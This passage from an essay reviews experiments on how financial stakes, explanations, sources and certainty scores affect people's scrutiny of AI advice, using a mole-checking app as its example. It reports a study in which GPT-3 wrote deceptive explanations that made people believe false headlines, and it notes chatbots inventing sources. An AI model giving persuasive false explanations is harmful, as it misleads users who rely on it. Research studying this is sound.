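The second experiment, with 287 online participants, varied when people learned about the bonus. The gap was 1.14 points without a bonus, 0.47 when the bonus was announced before the reports, and 1.25 when it was announced only after people had listened, so the late bonus did not help. If the woman with the mole reads "harmless" without much interest and learns a week later that her mother once had melanoma, her first impression may be hard to undo. She can at least photograph the mole again, whereas the participants could not replay the reports.

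The extra vigilance may simply have meant that people stopped listening to the speaker who told lies. Pantazi and colleagues found no sign that people with a bonus took longer or judged the true statements more accurately. In the second experiment, people who knew about a bonus in advance were more likely to mistake the false statements for ones they had never heard.

That strategy is sensible, but it works only for someone who knows which speaker is lying. In the calculation above, the experimenters had made $d$ almost certain. Pantazi and colleagues accept this limit and cite evidence that money alone often isn't enough. For example, Speckmann and Unkelbach found in 2022 that payment did not effectively reduce people's tendency to find repeated statements truer. An unexplained verdict such as "harmless" isn't labelled as right or wrong, so greater motivation may not help the app's user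 much unless she can also find a way to check it.

Pantazi and colleagues also suspect that people respond less to others' potential losses than to their own. In their earlier work, neither professional judges nor people who had to account for their decisions were better at disregarding false statements. This evidence is indirect because the judges were not sentencing a real person.

### What people say about AI in serious settings

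Much of the early work on stakes and AI asked people for opinions. Ashoori and Weisz (2019), in *In AI We Trust?*, had 320 online participants read two short descriptions of decisions involving AI, one about planning a customer's meals and the other about setting a prison sentence. Participants rated the decision process on four-point scales. They recognised that the sentencing decision was more serious, rating the stress of a bad outcome at 6.3 out of 7, compared with 3.7 for the meals.

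Participants trusted the AI less in the prison case than in the meal-planning case. They rated its trustworthiness 2.0 on average, compared with 2.4 for meal planning, and its technical competence 2.2, compared with 2.7. They rated its reliability, meaning whether the process would give consistent results, the same in both cases. The setting accounted for about 8% of the variation in trustworthiness ratings and 15% in competence ratings, after allowing for the other factors in the study.

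However, a prison sentence differs from a meal plan in more than its consequences. Many participants objected to AI sentencing because a machine has no empathy or moral sense, but none raised this objection to the meal plans. They may have thought sentencing is the wrong kind of job for an AI, whatever the stakes. The competence scale included a statement that using AI was "appropriate in this scenario", which may be why the gap was widest on that scale. To separate the effect of the stakes from that of the subject, researchers would need to test a low-stakes legal decision, such as a parking fine, and a high-stakes meal plan, such as one for a customer with a severe nut allergy.

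A survey with more scenarios is inconclusive. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, questioned 610 people in Italy, most of them students, between 2022 and 2024. "Algority" is their word for a readiness to give algorithms the authority people might otherwise give human experts. One question was whether respondents would follow a navigation system or a friend's directions. Another was who should try them for a crime they had not committed, with choices that included judges, a jury, an AI and various combinations.

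People who trusted automation more were slightly more willing to defer to it. The correlation was 0.16 for navigation and 0.18 for the criminal trial, so trust explained only about 3% of the variation in each case. Milella and Cabitza describe deference as linked to trust particularly in high-stakes scenarios, but such similar correlations give little support for that. They also don't show whether people defer less in court than when navigating, because the two questions offered different sets of answers and the paper doesn't compare the overall level of deference.

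Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They asked 364 people to play either a military operator looking for security risks or a social-media moderator protecting children from harmful pictures. Each participant watched an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI made one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless. Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

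The AI's errors significantly affected trust, but the setting, military or social media, made no significant difference overall. Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones, and it was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last. Compared with no errors, a severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and by 0.55 in the social-media setting. Only the military drop was statistically significant, and Freel and colleagues conclude that people forgive such errors less readily when more is at stake. But the social-media drop was not small, and they found no significant interaction between the setting and the kind of error in their overall analysis, so the effect of a late severe error may not really differ between the two settings.

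Participants in these studies never had to decide whether to act on an AI's answer. Someone who says courts shouldn't trust AI may still accept its answer to a hard question when she is alone and can't think of a better answer.

### Wrong answers about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured people's behaviour with real money at stake. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants faced the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

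The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have learned from text, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. Some leading models answered most of the questions correctly. The researchers counted a participant as suspending judgement if she left the response blank, typed something random or wrote that she didn't know. A hesitant response such as "green?" counted as an answer.

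In Study 1a, 314 people answered questions with or without the option of asking the AI. Those without it suspended judgement on 36% of the questions, and those with it on 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b repeated the experiment with 310 people, using pre-recorded answers from the same model. The difference was larger, with rates of 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added stakes. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, while the rest neither won nor lost money on their answers. In Study 2 (812 people), the payments were explained once, and participants were also asked how confident they were in each answer. In Study 3 (843 people), the payment rule appeared with every film question, and there was no confidence question. Study 4 (853 people) was like Study 3, except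 that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| | No AI, no stakes | AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended judgement, Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Suspended judgement, Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Suspended judgement, Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Suspended judgement, Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Suspended judgement, Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
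| Answered correctly, Study 2 | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Answered correctly, Study 3 | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Answered correctly, Study 4 | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every study, people with AI hardly ever said that they didn't know. They also got fewer questions right than people without it, so the AI must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, not just filled gaps in people's knowledge. Some of their correct answers may also have been copied from the AI. One of the 18 recorded suggestions was that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, which the researchers accepted as correct. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right about 6% of the time, or more often if they shortened the suggestions to vaguer answers.

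Stakes made people less dependent on the AI. In Study 3, participants asked for its answer on 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake and on 5.27 when it wasn't. With stakes, they also suspended judgement more often (8% compared with 2%) and were right more often (16% compared with 11%). In Study 4, participants always saw the AI's answer, yet stakes still doubled their accuracy from 7% to 14%, so at least some of them must have looked at the suggestion and rejected it.

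When errors cost them money, people with AI may have relied more on their own knowledge of the films. They may instead have looked up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record, but this is less likely. If higher stakes had led many people to search online, we would expect people without AI to improve too, and they did so in Study 2 but not in Studies 3 and 4.

Financial stakes changed people's confidence much less than their behaviour. In Study 2, people without a stake reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Among people with AI, stakes lowered average confidence only to 74, a difference within the margin of error, even though those with a stake asked the AI less and did better.

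### Stakes and AI did not interact

Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes. People who risk losing money should decline to answer more often, but a fluent answer on the screen might tempt them to respond anyway. In statistical terms they expected a negative interaction, meaning that stakes would raise suspension by less with AI than without it. In Study 3, the interaction in percentage points was

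$$(7.8-1.7) - (40.7-31.7) \approx -3$$

The interaction between AI and stakes was in the predicted direction but far from significant, and the interactions in Studies 2 and 4 weren't significant either. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI and stakes act largely independently. AI greatly reduces suspension whether or not money is at stake, and stakes modestly increase it with or without AI.

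The data don't rule out a moderate interaction. The margin of error in Study 3 was about 8 points either way, so AI could have cancelled the effect of the stakes or added 5 points to it. Combining the three studies, weighted by precision, gives an interaction of about −2 points with a margin of error of 4 or 5.

The answer also depends on how we measure the change. Stakes raised suspension by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, but 6 points is a large increase from a starting rate under 2%. The odds of suspending judgement rather than answering rose by a factor of about one and a half without AI and nearly five with it. Measured by odds, stakes seem to matter more when people have AI, which is the opposite of the prediction. On either measure, people with AI suspended judgement much less often under stakes than people without AI did when nothing was at stake.

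Studies 3 and 4 did find an interaction for accuracy, with higher stakes helping only people with AI. This makes sense because money can make people think twice before copying an answer that contradicts what they remember, even though it can't help them remember a film they have never seen. These analyses were exploratory, and Study 2 found no such interaction.

Wrong answers in Study 3 show the same pattern. Without AI, stakes reduced them from about 41% to 32%, entirely because people declined more questions. With AI, they fell from about 88% to 76%, and roughly half of that drop came from people giving right answers instead.

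### How much ten cents can show

The payment rule gave people less reason to decline than it may seem. If a right answer earns $g$, a wrong one loses $l$ and declining earns nothing, then someone who thinks she has a probability $p$ of being right gains by answering whenever

$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

A right answer earned 10 cents and an error cost 10 cents, so people should answer if they think they are more likely right than wrong. These stakes therefore gave people who trusted the AI a reason to answer. If an error cost 90 cents instead, they should answer only if they are more than 90% sure.

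Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But people with AI and money at stake were 74% confident on average, well above the 50% at which answering pays, so they may have kept the same threshold as everyone else and been too sure of the AI. People without AI averaged 38% confidence and still answered about four in five questions, which suggests that their threshold, if anyone's, was too low for the payments. We can't tell from these ratings which explanation is right, because the averages don't show differences between questions and people rated their confidence only after answering.

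The researchers argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants, like those in Shaw and Nave's puzzle studies, had little reason to suspect this when they started, so relying on the AI was not necessarily foolish, even though it was costly. Under Study 3's payment rule, the average participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, while someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

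Ten cents is also too little to justify much checking. A right answer was worth 20 cents more than a wrong one, so if someone thought the AI had a 10% chance of being wrong and that a search would certainly find the right answer, the search would be worth 2 cents to her. Most people would not spend a minute on that. The woman with the mole may lose her life if the answer is wrong, so she would probably be willing to check more than these experiments suggest, though they don't show that she could do it well.

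Suspending judgement is also an imperfect sign of scrutiny. An impatient participant without AI can leave the box empty, which counts as suspending judgement, while an equally impatient one with AI can copy the AI's answer. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore have nothing to do with caution.

Because almost all the advice was wrong, the experiments also can't show whether stakes helped people tell good advice from bad or made them warier of all advice, since either would have improved their accuracy. Shaw and Nave's incentive study is more encouraging because participants rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, though they received feedback as well as money.

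Film trivia may also be a special case, because people who don't remember the colour of a football shirt can't work it out by reasoning. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the same effect wherever an AI readily supplies a confident answer, but they haven't tested other topics or an AI that is usually right. Participants may also have thought that a wrong answer about a film hardly matters, regardless of the payment rule.

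### Whether simulated gravity counts as stakes

These experiments used real but trivial amounts of money. Other researchers have studied grave decisions in simulations. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had participants judge whether simulated targets were enemy combatants or civilians and decide whether to kill them. A robot agreed or disagreed with each judgement at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

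If stakes are what someone gains or loses by a decision, this simulation had almost none, because nobody could die and participants could lose only the satisfaction of having done well. By the same standard, Ashoori and Weisz did not vary the stakes for their participants, because the participants themselves did not face prison. Freel and colleagues did not vary their participants' stakes either.

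People can care about imagined consequences. One of Freel's participants wrote that the AI's mistake "could have ended lives", and Ashoori and Weisz's participants rated a bad prison sentence as far more stressful than a bad meal plan. A description that makes a decision feel serious may also make people more careful. Pilots and surgeons train on simulators partly because people can take a simulation seriously.

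People who feel that a decision is serious don't necessarily check the AI's output more. A participant who finds a decision frightening may be glad to rely on the AI for part of it. Milella and Cabitza cite evidence that people are more inclined to trust AI as the perceived risk of a decision rises, which conflicts with the lower trust that Ashoori and Weisz found for prison sentences.

We can't tell from the robot experiment how the imagined gravity of the task affected scrutiny, because the study compared different versions of the robot and had no trivial version of the task. Participants may have been more careful than in an ordinary game and still deferred to the robot too often, or they may have treated it as an ordinary game. A fairer test would give everyone the same blurred pictures and the same advice, but tell half of them that they are choosing targets for a missile and the other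 half that they are sorting photographs for an album. If the missile description made people reject more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, then imagined gravity would have improved their scrutiny, as we hope real stakes do.

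## How explanations change scrutiny

Higher stakes can make people want to check an AI's answer, but they don't give people anything to check it with. An explanation might. The word covers anything that comes with a verdict to show why people should believe it, and the mole app could add four kinds to "harmless":

- A written rationale, such as "The mole has an even border and a single colour."
- Highlighted features, such as an outline of the mole drawn on the woman's photograph.
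- Evidence or sources, such as photographs of similar moles that doctors have diagnosed, or a link to a dermatology website.
- Stated uncertainty, such as "85% certain".

Any of these can help her scrutinise the verdict. The outline lets her see whether the app has traced the mole or a hair lying across it. The rationale lets her check whether the border is even, but not whether an even border means the mole is harmless. She can compare her mole with the photographs, or follow the link to read about warning signs the app didn't assess. The percentage gives her almost nothing to check, but if such figures match how often the app is right, she can use them to decide which verdicts to take to a doctor.

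An explanation can make an AI's verdict more convincing even if the user checks nothing. An outline looks precise, and a link suggests that some expert agrees.

To separate these two effects, experiments again have to compare how people respond to right and wrong verdicts.

### Reasons that contain no information

People sometimes respond to a reason without considering its content. In a study published in 1978 by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked people at a photocopier for permission to go first. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as evidence that people comply more often when a request comes with a reason, even a trivial or nonsensical one. The best-known reason in the study was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. It increased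 compliance when the favour was small, but when the person had many pages to copy, it was no more effective than giving no reason.

Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to computer systems in 2019 with "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but have no useful content. For example, the mole app might display "Harmless, because our analysis found no signs of danger", which repeats the verdict in other words instead of giving a reason. Such explanations can increase trust in a system, according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, but people may trust a system more without following more of its advice.

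Empty reasons seem to affect people differently from absurd ones, such as the one about sentient laptops that moved people away from a moral recommendation. Only an absurd reason gives the reader something to object to. We would expect both results if people check explanations mainly for obvious faults.

### More convincing, right or wrong

Explanations with real content can have the same weakness. In the law-school experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people accept an AI's advice more often whether or not it was right. Participants needed a way to tell which answers were wrong.

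Chatbots have since made it easy to produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such explanations on 308 American adults. Participants answered factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies with ChatGPT. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. In each group of four, one answer was a bare sentence, one came with a paragraph of explanation, one with three links to sources, and one with both the explanation and the links.

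The researchers picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so that participants would want help. They did not ask participants for an answer before showing them Theta's, so the table shows how often the two matched, not how often Theta changed someone's mind. The values of $d'$, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, are approximate and begin below zero because the wrong answers were tempting, so only the differences between rows matter.

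| Theta's reply | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by about 5. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the two increases, so the result doesn't show that the explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

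Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations without sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Participants could also write a follow-up question for Theta. They did so for 65% of the wrong answers that came without explanation or sources, but for only 28% of those that came with an explanation. Part of that drop is expected, since the obvious follow-up to a bare answer is "why?". Still, asking for reasons is a form of scrutiny, and participants asked no more often when the explanation supported a wrong answer than when it supported a right one.

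Bayes' rule tells us how much an explanation $E$ ought to convince someone:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(E\mid\text{right})}{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}$$

If a system writes equally plausible explanations for right and wrong answers, the last fraction is 1, and a plausible explanation shouldn't change the reader's confidence at all. Theta's explanations deserved slightly more credit, because 3 of the 12 for wrong answers contradicted themselves and none of the 12 for right answers did. A reader who knew this, started with even odds, looked for a contradiction and found none should have moved to odds of

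$$\frac{1}{1}\times\frac{12/12}{9/12} = \frac{4}{3}$$

That means going from 50% to about 57% sure. An explanation that passes a check is some evidence for the answer, but only if the reader made the check.

### Agreement that proves nothing

An AI system can also show the separate assessments that went into its verdict. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw an AI's overall verdict on each of 16 cars, and 12 of these verdicts were correct. Some people also saw separate assessments based on the photographs alone and the technical details alone, and some saw written explanations.

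People who saw only the overall verdict followed it 68% of the time when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. Those who saw the separate assessments and the explanations followed it 77% and 65% of the time. Both rates were about 9 points higher, and the groups hardly differed in how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones ($d'$ was about 0.31 and 0.38). The second group made more correct decisions (67% compared with 62%) because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right, but they would have reached 75% by accepting every verdict.

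When the AI's separate assessments of a car's photographs and details led to the same conclusion, showing this agreement raised acceptance of right verdicts from 71% to 80% and of wrong ones from 62.5% to 75%. When the assessments disagreed, showing this had almost no effect. The researchers had chosen cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its assessments agreed or not, so agreement was no reason to trust a verdict more. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes.

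The mole app could create the same impression by showing "Shape: harmless. Colour: harmless. Overall: harmless." The woman might think these were three separate opinions, even though one program produced them all.

### Explanations with a visible flaw

Maynard's view is that people accept fluent AI prose too easily, while Mercier's is that bad reasons put people off. So far, these results fit Maynard's view better. But a bad reason can put people off only if they can see that it is bad. The three explanations in which Theta contradicted itself give some idea of how people respond when they can see this. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half.

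People agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, 83.3% of those with consistent explanations, and 69.7% of those whose explanations contradicted themselves. A visible contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, but most people still agreed with an answer that the explanation itself refuted. The evidence is limited because Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in ChatGPT's text rather than planting them, and they occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

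Danry and colleagues studied logical flaws in AI explanations. They had GPT-3, an early language model, complete sentences such as "This is false because…" for true statements and "This is true because…" for false ones. The 589 participants each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from the AI and could revise their rating. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation. The main results concern the headlines.

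A wrong label with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a wrong explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. By these estimates, the label accounted for about 70% of the combined effect.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The rating scale could explain this even if falsehoods are no more persuasive. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 can raise that rating by only one point when the AI confirms the headline, but can lower it by three when the AI contradicts it.

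The researchers also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. In a valid one, the label must be right if the explanation is true. Two rationales for the mole verdict illustrate the difference:

- "All moles under six millimetres are harmless, and yours is four" is valid, but its first claim is false, because some melanomas are smaller than that.
- "Most adults have moles, so yours is harmless" is invalid, though its first claim is true.

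A lay user can reject the second rationale just by thinking about it. To reject the first, she has to know something about melanomas.

For false headlines, invalid explanations led to belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones. This roughly matches the 0.32 points that a wrong explanation had added, so an invalid argument may have been about as persuasive as no argument, which fits Mercier's account. For true headlines that the AI called false, however, invalid explanations were not detectably less misleading than valid ones. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, which may account for some of the difference.

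### Whether knowledge protects people

In the headline experiment, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when the AI explained why it was supposedly true. This appears to support Maynard's suspicion that sophisticated users are more vulnerable, even though knowing more about a subject ought to make flaws easier to see. But people only rated their own knowledge, and an explanation may have made them feel that they knew more.

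Medical students are a better contrast with lay users because they have at least some training in judging clinical reasons. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each, with five possible diagnoses per case. The students divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw GPT-4o's advice with or without clinical reasons, and then divided the points again. The advice was right about 73% of the time.

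Reasons raised the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. (The paper's abstract gives somewhat different effect sizes, but in the same directions.) The most striking cases were students who began with the right diagnosis and then received a wrong one from the AI. The average probability they gave to the right diagnosis fell from about 80% to 36% when the AI gave no reasons, and to 21% when it did.

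If explanations can lead medical students to abandon a correct diagnosis, we can't expect lay users to find the flaws in medical explanations. Lay users may have no correct diagnosis to abandon, but they have less knowledge to help them recognise a plausible mistake.

### Sources and evidence

Sources helped users tell right answers from wrong ones, which explanations alone did not. In the experiment with Theta, links to sources raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Kim and colleagues found a significant difference between these two effects. When a wrong answer came with an explanation as well as sources, agreement went back up to 77%.

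The improvement is surprising, because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and people opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with.

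Some participants also judged answers by whether they included links. Twenty-nine wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources. In this experiment, links were as common with wrong answers as with right ones, so their presence did not indicate accuracy. The links were useful because their content was real, relevant and mostly accurate. Chatbots have also been known to invent sources, and readers who trust a link without opening it have no protection against that.

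*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made the evidence easier to reach by putting two documents on the same screen as an AI's verdict, each opened with one click. The 208 participants judged the AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw how certain the AI was. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, and another an explanation of what had made the AI more or less certain. A control group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty score. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research".

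This time people did read the evidence. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.0, far higher than in the experiments with Theta or used cars. The comparison is loose, because "do more research" lets participants doubt a verdict without deciding that it is wrong. The instructions also described the evidence as reasonably reliable. And since every group had the documents, we can't tell how much of this success was due to them.

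The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but it did affect how much they read. In the control group, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received written explanations. The explanations apparently replaced some checking without making people detectably worse at choosing which verdicts to use. They may have summarised the documents well enough, but a user who reads only the summary depends on its accuracy.

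The control group's sentence resembled one of Eiband's placebic explanations, yet people rated its usefulness 4.7 out of 7, not far below the 5.1 they gave to explanations of the verdict. Evidence can also persuade superficially. The researchers had hidden where the documents came from, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

People who trusted the AI more also used its verdicts more (r = 0.425), with trust accounting for about 18% of the variation in use. They reported using the explanations more and the evidence less. These results are so close to those in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that the two works may well describe the same data, so we shouldn't count them as independent support. Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations between trust and use within each of the three groups. The overall correlation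 could be positive only if the groups differed greatly, but the study detected no differences between them in trust or use, so some of these figures are probably wrong.

### Stated uncertainty

The fact-checking experiment also tested the fourth kind of explanation, a certainty score. People used 63% of the verdicts with a high score and 47% of those with a low one. The researchers had balanced the materials so that high and low scores came equally often with right and wrong verdicts. The score therefore changed what people did without giving them any information about which verdicts were right.

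Participants had no way of knowing that, and outside the laboratory a certainty score may well be informative. Its value depends on how often the system is right at each level of certainty, and users can't work that out from a single verdict. The scores can also be hard to interpret. One claim received the verdict "False" with 31% certainty, which would mean the claim was more likely true if the score were read as a probability. Some participants also found the written explanations of the AI's uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

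Khanna and colleagues showed some medical students a single recommended diagnosis and others probabilities for several diagnoses. When the advice was wrong, adding reasons made the students less accurate, including those who saw probabilities.

### Two opposed effects in one experiment

An explanation may make a person more critical and more trusting at the same time. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, tested for both effects. Two hundred people judged whether 12 cars were worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer, and could change their own. About half also saw features of each car highlighted to show how much they had influenced the AI. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time.

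After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings related to the number of times a person had given up a right answer for the AI's wrong one:

- People who found the AI more transparent made fewer of these bad switches, if they were alike in trust and in the responsibility they assigned to the AI (−0.255).
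- But people who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more, and those with more trust made more bad switches (+0.211).
- They also held the AI more responsible for the outcome, which again went with more bad switches (+0.217).

The sum is the overall relation:

$$-0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173$$

Overall, people who found the AI more transparent were misled by it slightly more often. In the mole case, an outline might lead the woman to look more closely at her photograph, but it might also make the app seem expert and the decision seem like the app's rather than hers.

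This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the highlighted features, but they could only measure transparency, trust and responsibility, and only after the task. Someone who had often followed the AI may have decided afterwards that she trusted it. Seeing the features was only weakly correlated with bad switches (0.105), which is within the range expected by chance in a sample of 200. If the two opposing effects are real, they may have largely cancelled out, and a researcher who looked only at the average would have missed them.

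### When an explanation exposes an error

Explanations can still improve decisions without prompting scrutiny, if they make people follow a reliable AI more often. In the medical-student experiment, explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points overall.

A stronger defence of explanations is that they can make an answer much easier to check. Suppose someone asks an AI whether 8,633 is prime, meaning that its only whole-number divisors are 1 and itself. If the AI answers only "no", she would have to try possible divisors one by one, up to 89. If it adds that 8,633 is 89 × 97, she can multiply the two numbers in a minute and be certain, because wrong factors would give a different product. But when the answer is "yes", an explanation such as "I found no divisors" leaves her with nearly all the checking still to do.

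According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that an explanation is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject the answer. This would account for the disappointing results with used cars, where the explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car or its price.

Explanations can work as their defenders say they should. One participant in the interviews that Kim and colleagues held before their main experiment asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant accepted its answer at first, then looked at the sources and found the mistake, which was much easier than working out the whole problem.

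Shaw and Nave's puzzles suggest that even an easy check only helps if people make it. Seven in ten answers about Theta's self-contradicting replies agreed with Theta, although people needed no special knowledge to notice the contradictions. An explanation can also draw attention away from the question itself. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors.

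The explanations that help therefore share two features. When the answer is wrong, the explanation contains a visible error or conflicts with something else the user can see. The user can also find that error or conflict with the knowledge she has, and with less effort than solving the problem herself. A fluent rationale often lacks the first feature, because a language model can write an equally good one for a wrong answer. A link to a medical paper may lack the second, because a lay user may not be able to understand the paper.

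Whether an explanation would help the woman with the mole depends on what the app got wrong. If it traced a hair or the wrong mole, an outline of what it traced would let her see the mistake at once. If it ignored the mole's growth, a rationale that mentioned only border and colour might make her notice that growth was missing. She could then tell a doctor about the growth she remembers, which she might not have thought to do after reading only "harmless".

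If the app had identified the mole's features correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from them, none of this would help. She would agree that the border is even and the colour uniform, which would make the wrong verdict more convincing. To guard against that kind of error, she would need to know how often the app had been wrong about moles that look like hers.

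## How stakes and explanations act together

An explanation helps only people who look at it. People say they want reasons more when more is at stake. We might expect a woman to press a "Why?" button more readily in an app that tells her a mole is harmless than in one that names garden flowers, because a missed melanoma could kill her. But when an experiment lets people ask for the reasons, some don't bother, and some would rather not know.

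### What people say they want

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked non-experts how important it was for an AI to be explainable, meaning that people could understand in non-technical terms how it reaches its decisions. In the first of seven studies, 170 Americans rated the importance of explainability for 20 uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 5 for an AI that reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises pictures. In two later samples, representative of the American and British populations, people rated explainability about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones.

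Parole differs from a photo album in more than its stakes, so Nussberger and colleagues also varied the stakes within a single use of AI, such as hiring or reviewing insurance claims. The 84 participants in that study rated explainability 0.85 points higher in the high-stakes versions. They also rated it about half a point higher when the AI allocated something scarce, perhaps because they wanted to know that the allocation was fair.

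In one study, participants used a slider to choose a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. One end was an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable, and the other was one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants favoured accuracy, and they did so more strongly when the stakes were high. A repeat with 1,344 people, each of whom saw only one level of stakes, found the same pattern, but the effect of the stakes was tiny (about 0.06 standard deviations).

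These answers conflict less than they seem to. If people want explanations to help them catch mistakes, a completely accurate AI has no mistakes for them to catch, and its accuracy matters more when mistakes would do more harm. But a real mole app makes mistakes, and its user seldom knows how many. Nussberger and colleagues also point out that they told participants accuracy meant making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound especially attractive.

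The studies date from before ChatGPT, and participants were rating imagined systems. Nobody had to spend any time reading an explanation.

### Who asks for an explanation

In Mei, Pang and colleagues' *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), participants saw the AI's explanation only if they asked for it. The study had 810 volunteers judge whether ten statements about food, such as "Pregnant women should be eating for two", were facts or myths. For each statement, they could answer at once or first ask to see ChatGPT's verdict, and those who saw the verdict could then ask for its explanation. To make the task feel serious, the researchers had everyone imagine that the answers would go into a pamphlet for a children's health organisation. They also warned participants that the AI could be wrong, as it was on four of the ten statements.

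People asked for the verdict on 30% of the statements and for the explanation on 23%, so they read the reasons about three-quarters of the time after seeing a verdict. The participants who received Theta's answers opened a source only about a quarter of the time, but reading a few sentences on the same page takes less effort than opening and reading a website.

Those who looked at the AI's verdicts did not do better overall:

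| | Looked at the verdict | Did not look |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 90% | 84% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 23% | 57% |

Because six in ten verdicts were right, these figures imply that people judged about 63% of the statements correctly when they looked at the verdict and 73% when they didn't. Part of the gap must come from people looking up the statements they found hardest. But people who saw a wrong verdict were correct only 23% of the time, far less often than if they had guessed between "fact" and "myth", so the wrong verdicts probably misled many of them. The figures don't show how much the explanations contributed.

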